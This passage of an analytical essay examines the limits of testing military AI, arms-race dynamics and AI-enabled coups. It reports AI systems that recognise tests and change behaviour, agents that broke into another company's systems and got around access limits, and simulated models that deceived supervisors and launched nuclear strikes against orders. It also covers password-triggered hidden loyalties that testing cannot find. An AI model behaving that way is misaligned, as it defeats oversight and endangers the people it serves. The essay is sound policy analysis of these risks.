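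| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

A simulator might run 30,000 trials overnight. The same number of hour-long live exercises would take almost three and a half years, even running day and night. To finish within the 30 days that Hegseth allows for deploying a new model, testers would have to complete one every 86 seconds. Their results would apply only to the version they tested, so an update could force them to start again.

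### When a clean record means little

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use, and that assumption fails if a system behaves differently during testing. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the most advanced AI systems can often tell that they are in a test, and sometimes change their behaviour. The paper cites OpenAI's safety documentation for its model GPT-6 Astra, among other sources.

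If a model recognises nine in ten tests as tests and always behaves well in those, only 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials are evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. Those 3,000 rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, but the testers think they have ruled out any rate above 1 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, the testers learn nothing about its ordinary behaviour. They cannot correct for this because they do not know how many tests the model recognised.

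All of this can happen without a model intending to deceive. A drone might obey recall orders on a test range because they always arrive over a clear radio link, but ignore garbled ones in battle.

An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose. The drone might always mistake a certain painted pattern for a tank, yet have a perfect record because the pattern never appeared in the trials. If the enemy discovers the fault, it can control how often the drone fails by painting the pattern on decoys or civilian buses.

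Directive 3000.09 rightly requires tests against an opponent who adapts. But the people who play the enemy in an exercise may have only a few weeks to find a weakness, while a real enemy can keep looking throughout the war and examine captured drones.

### Has the language of AI safety weakened older standards?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, think the industry's idea of safety has made these problems worse. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they accuse AI companies and some safety organisations of "safety revisionism", or using the terms of safety engineering while changing what they mean.

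Their model of good practice is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr thought engineers should estimate a risk and public institutions should decide how much of it to accept. He suggested that nuclear power should not expose anyone to a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000. No public body has set a comparable limit for military AI, so developers in effect choose their own.

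Khlaaf and Myers West's two main examples of changed terms are "safety case" and "red-teaming". A safety case used to mean a structured argument, with evidence, that a system was safe enough for a particular use and setting. AI companies now use the term for much broader claims, such as that a model will not try to undermine their safety measures, without saying how often it may do so. In computer security, red-teaming means staging a realistic attack to test how well an organisation detects and responds to it. In AI it has come to mean prompting a model to see whether it produces something harmful.

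Both of the newer practices can uncover real faults, but an officer who reads "safety case" in a supplier's documents may wrongly believe that the system has met the older standard. If buyers ask for safety but cannot check it, suppliers can satisfy them by using the right terms without making the system safe.

The two authors also object to general benchmarks. Aviation authorities certify each aircraft design against specific requirements, rather than relying on its maker's general skill at building vehicles. Similarly, a model's score on puzzles is a poor guide to how often it will mistranslate an intercepted phone call in Arabic. Israel has used such models to help transcribe and translate intercepted calls in Gaza, although the models were known to be weaker in Arabic than in English.

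Errors also accumulate when one program passes its results to another. Software might translate a call, identify the speaker, find his house and estimate how many civilians are nearby. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it gets all four right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), so nearly one proposed target in five contains an error even though each component seems accurate.

This criticism is convincing about vocabulary and about the need to test each use separately. Its claim that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data goes too far, since recent models solve many problems that their developers never gave them. By the end of summer 2026 there were also incident reports of models trying to get around their safeguards, a risk this criticism treats as speculation. A traditional safety case for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, would have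 to cover that risk. Older standards also do not guarantee that anyone will act on the results, as the known but uncorrected fault in the Patriot's software showed.

### What developers could not prevent in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, investigated the attack and published a report in August. Rendall and colleagues cite this report and OpenAI's own as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get a reward. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in July.

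Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI announced a wider pause in September after one of its agents got around limits on internet access. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

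These decisions are evidence of demand for controllability. OpenAI gave up training time and a product launch while competing with several strong rivals, which is stronger evidence than a promise to be careful. But it acted only after its agents had attacked another company, so it may have wanted to protect its reputation and avoid lawsuits as much as to make its AI controllable.

The evidence on whether developers can supply controllable AI is more worrying. OpenAI had trained these agents, could inspect what they did, and had strong reasons to keep them within their limits, but it still failed to do so. A defence ministry that buys a finished model usually knows less about it and has fewer ways to fix it. However, hacking tests encourage a model to break into systems, so they may overstate how often the same model would misbehave in a task such as sorting radar reports.

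Simulated crises give some evidence from a more military setting. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues on 12 language models. Some models deceived their supervisors without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not solve the problem. Companies have since replaced those models, and models may behave differently in a real war, but the experiment tested the kind of obedience that a commander wants.

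Testing did work for GPT-6.1 Astra, because it is much easier to show that a system is hard to control than to show that it is easy to control. A few clear failures are enough to reject a model, while even 30,000 successes leave some doubt. A demand for control can therefore remove the worst systems from the market without revealing which of the others are safe. The demand also has to come early enough. Hegseth's 30-day deadline starts when a developer releases a model to the public, so it did not start for Astra, which OpenAI withheld out of caution.

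### The trap in racing for superintelligence

An army that discovers a fault in its drones can ground them and buy others. It might not get a second chance with superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody knows when or whether anyone will build it, but some people who want the United States to race for it expect that the first country to build it will gain a decisive military advantage.

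Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this expectation and argue that it makes racing self-defeating. If superintelligence could defeat any army and disable any nuclear deterrent, a project to build it would create three dangers for the state behind it:

- **War.** A rival would regard the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before it was finished.
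- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. To get so far ahead of every rival, it would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones.

Secrecy does not help much, because the leader loses its lead if foreign spies can steal the research, and the rival has more reason to attack if they cannot.

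Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let q be the chance that the rival races. Holding back is then worth 10(1 − q) and racing is worth 2(1 − q) + q, so a state should hold back if

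10(1 − q) > 2(1 − q) + q, which simplifies to q < 8/9.

With these numbers, a state should race only if it is almost 90% sure that its rival will. But this result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone, which is low because Katzke and Futerman expect even the winner to suffer. If that payoff were 9, a state should hold back only if it thought its rival was less than 50% likely to race. If the payoff were more than 10, it should race whatever its rival did.

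Leaders could easily expect to gain more from AI than their country would. Concentrated power is a danger to citizens, but a president or general who expects to hold that power may see it as a benefit. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put their own survival first, whereas the dictators Talmadge describes put their personal rule first.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state that puts survival first would race. In this case, the United States believes there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would escape its control. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build the system if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad. It therefore goes ahead. Inspections that reduced the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, so the argument for racing depends on whether states can check what their rivals are doing.

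Such checks may be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest in *The Manhattan Trap*, where they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to both military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military AI recognisable. Vaynman and Volpe have the better case for now, because the leading companies sell closely related models to the public and to armed forces.

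Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody has a way to measure in advance whether an AI system is dangerous. Nuclear inspectors did have a suitable measurement for a treaty on medium-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from the warheads.

Fearon, another contributor to the Kreps volume, doubts that anyone could gain a decisive advantage. A country could protect its nuclear weapons from a superintelligent attacker with decoys, random movements and computers cut off from any network. The attacker could never rehearse the strike in realistic conditions. The limits of testing would discourage aggression too, since a leader would have to risk the country on a plan that had to work perfectly the first time. If Fearon is right and leaders believe him, the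 most powerful motive for racing disappears.

### Peace by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to restrain one another by force. They reject a voluntary pause because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it. They also reject a government crash programme because rivals would attack it. Instead, each state would know that the others would sabotage its AI project if it tried to use AI to dominate them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war, and believe it already describes the situation between the major powers.

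A state would begin with espionage and then, if necessary, secretly tamper with its rival's training data or model so that the finished system performed poorly. After that it could launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally strike them with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections, to keep such a conflict from spreading.

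Better control would not protect a project from sabotage, because a state whose rival is about to build superintelligence is in danger whether the rival loses control of it or keeps control and uses it. MAIM could slow a race and give researchers more time, but it would not directly reward whoever built the more controllable system.

Sabotage could make AI less controllable. A saboteur who corrupts training data to weaken a model may also make it less predictable, and its owner may deploy it without noticing. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that developers often cannot foresee the results of a training run, which helps to hide an attack. For the same reason, a government might mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage and retaliate.

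Rendall and colleagues question whether cyberattacks would stop a determined state. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looked harmless. They accept that either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, but by then there could be little time left. Mueller adds that the victim of a covert attack may be unable to identify the attacker, which makes it hard to deter attacks by threatening retaliation.

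*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how rivalry affects the risks that leaders accept. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of losing control above 10%, over 30,000 times Compton's limit, if they thought the alternative was defeat.

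Showing that a risk is below three in a million would take a million trials without a failure, by the rule of three. Nobody could run that many on a system whose first failure might be impossible to recover from. Compton had calculations based on well-understood physics, whereas leaders deciding whether to approve a superintelligent system would depend on experts who disagree, and they would badly want to hear that it was safe.

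### Should rivals share their safety methods?

Rendall and colleagues published *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* in October 2026. They list three ways a race could end badly: the United States could lose it, provoke a war, or lose control of the winning system. They first criticise Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could give up part of it to work on safety when necessary.

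They reply that China might attack before the United States had finished, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. The US government would also have to want to use its lead to make AI safer, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. In the race models, the size of the lead also limits how much the leader can slow down for safety without being overtaken.

They also doubt that a race for superintelligence has begun. China does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to build it first, and the United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. They think talk of a race comes mostly from Americans, some in the technology industry, and could cause one. This is plausible, but public behaviour is limited evidence about a programme that any government would have reason to hide.

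Their most practical proposal is for states to share what they learn about alignment, since no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. They cite as a precedent the information about permissive action links that the United States gave the Soviet Union.

The comparison with warhead locks works only for some methods. A lock did not help a Soviet warhead reach its target, but a training method that made AI agents follow orders reliably would also improve a rival's drones, so governments might refuse to share it. States would probably share ways of detecting dangerous behaviour more readily than ways of making AI more obedient.

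### An army that never refuses

If all this research succeeded, a commander would have machines that always obeyed her. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that such machines could help a few people, or even one, seize a country, including an established democracy.

At present even a dictator needs soldiers to fight for him and officials to carry out his decisions, as the summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways this dependence restrains governments, both of which automation weakens. A government cannot badly mistreat its security forces or the communities they come from, because those forces might overthrow it or let someone else do so. Members of the forces can also refuse particular orders.

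Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to a coup. A head of state could replace people with AI loyal to him personally. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a system that appears to serve the state. Or a small group could keep for itself AI that surpasses the best human experts in strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) illustrates the third route with an AI company executive who shares unrestricted access to the company's next system with a few trusted researchers.

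A foreign enemy could also take over an automated army. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a successful cyberattack would give the attacker control of the weapons, whereas a conventional attack only destroys them.

Testing will almost never reveal a well-hidden loyalty in an AI system. If a system changes sides when it receives a ten-letter password, there are about 141 trillion (26¹⁰) possible passwords, and 30,000 random guesses would almost certainly miss the right one. The strong links in nuclear weapons are hard to trigger by chance for the same reason. To find a hidden loyalty, auditors would have to examine how developers trained the system and who had access to it.

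One objection to the coup argument is that it does not yet apply, because drones still need people to arm, launch and repair them, and those people can refuse. But a regime would not need to replace everyone. The earlier estimate for Syria's Alawites suggests that partial automation could be enough for a regime drawn from a minority.

Davidson and colleagues propose to audit AI systems for secret loyalties, give several groups access to the most capable ones, increase government oversight of AI companies, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. Using several suppliers would protect a country against a treacherous executive at one of them, but much less against a president, who could command all the systems at once, especially if every contract allowed "any lawful use".

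Another safeguard would be AI that refuses illegal orders. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligent system would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as we want soldiers to refuse illegal commands. This conflicts with the complete obedience that armed forces may want. Somebody would also have to decide on the principles, and who decides was part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A narrow rule might be easier to accept, since an army that fights abroad would lose little if its drones refused to attack its own country's parliament. But an enemy might then use the parliament building as a refuge, and a coup leader might find an engineer to remove the rule.

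A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* sees some good news in the scenario, because if AI could seize a country on one person's orders and then hand him power, somebody would have solved much of the alignment problem. But the commenter also thinks an attempted coup would make it easier for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The coup leader would have to trust the AI with everything and could not easily use people to check on it. The officers he removed because they might disobey him would also have been the people most likely to notice the AI disobeying.
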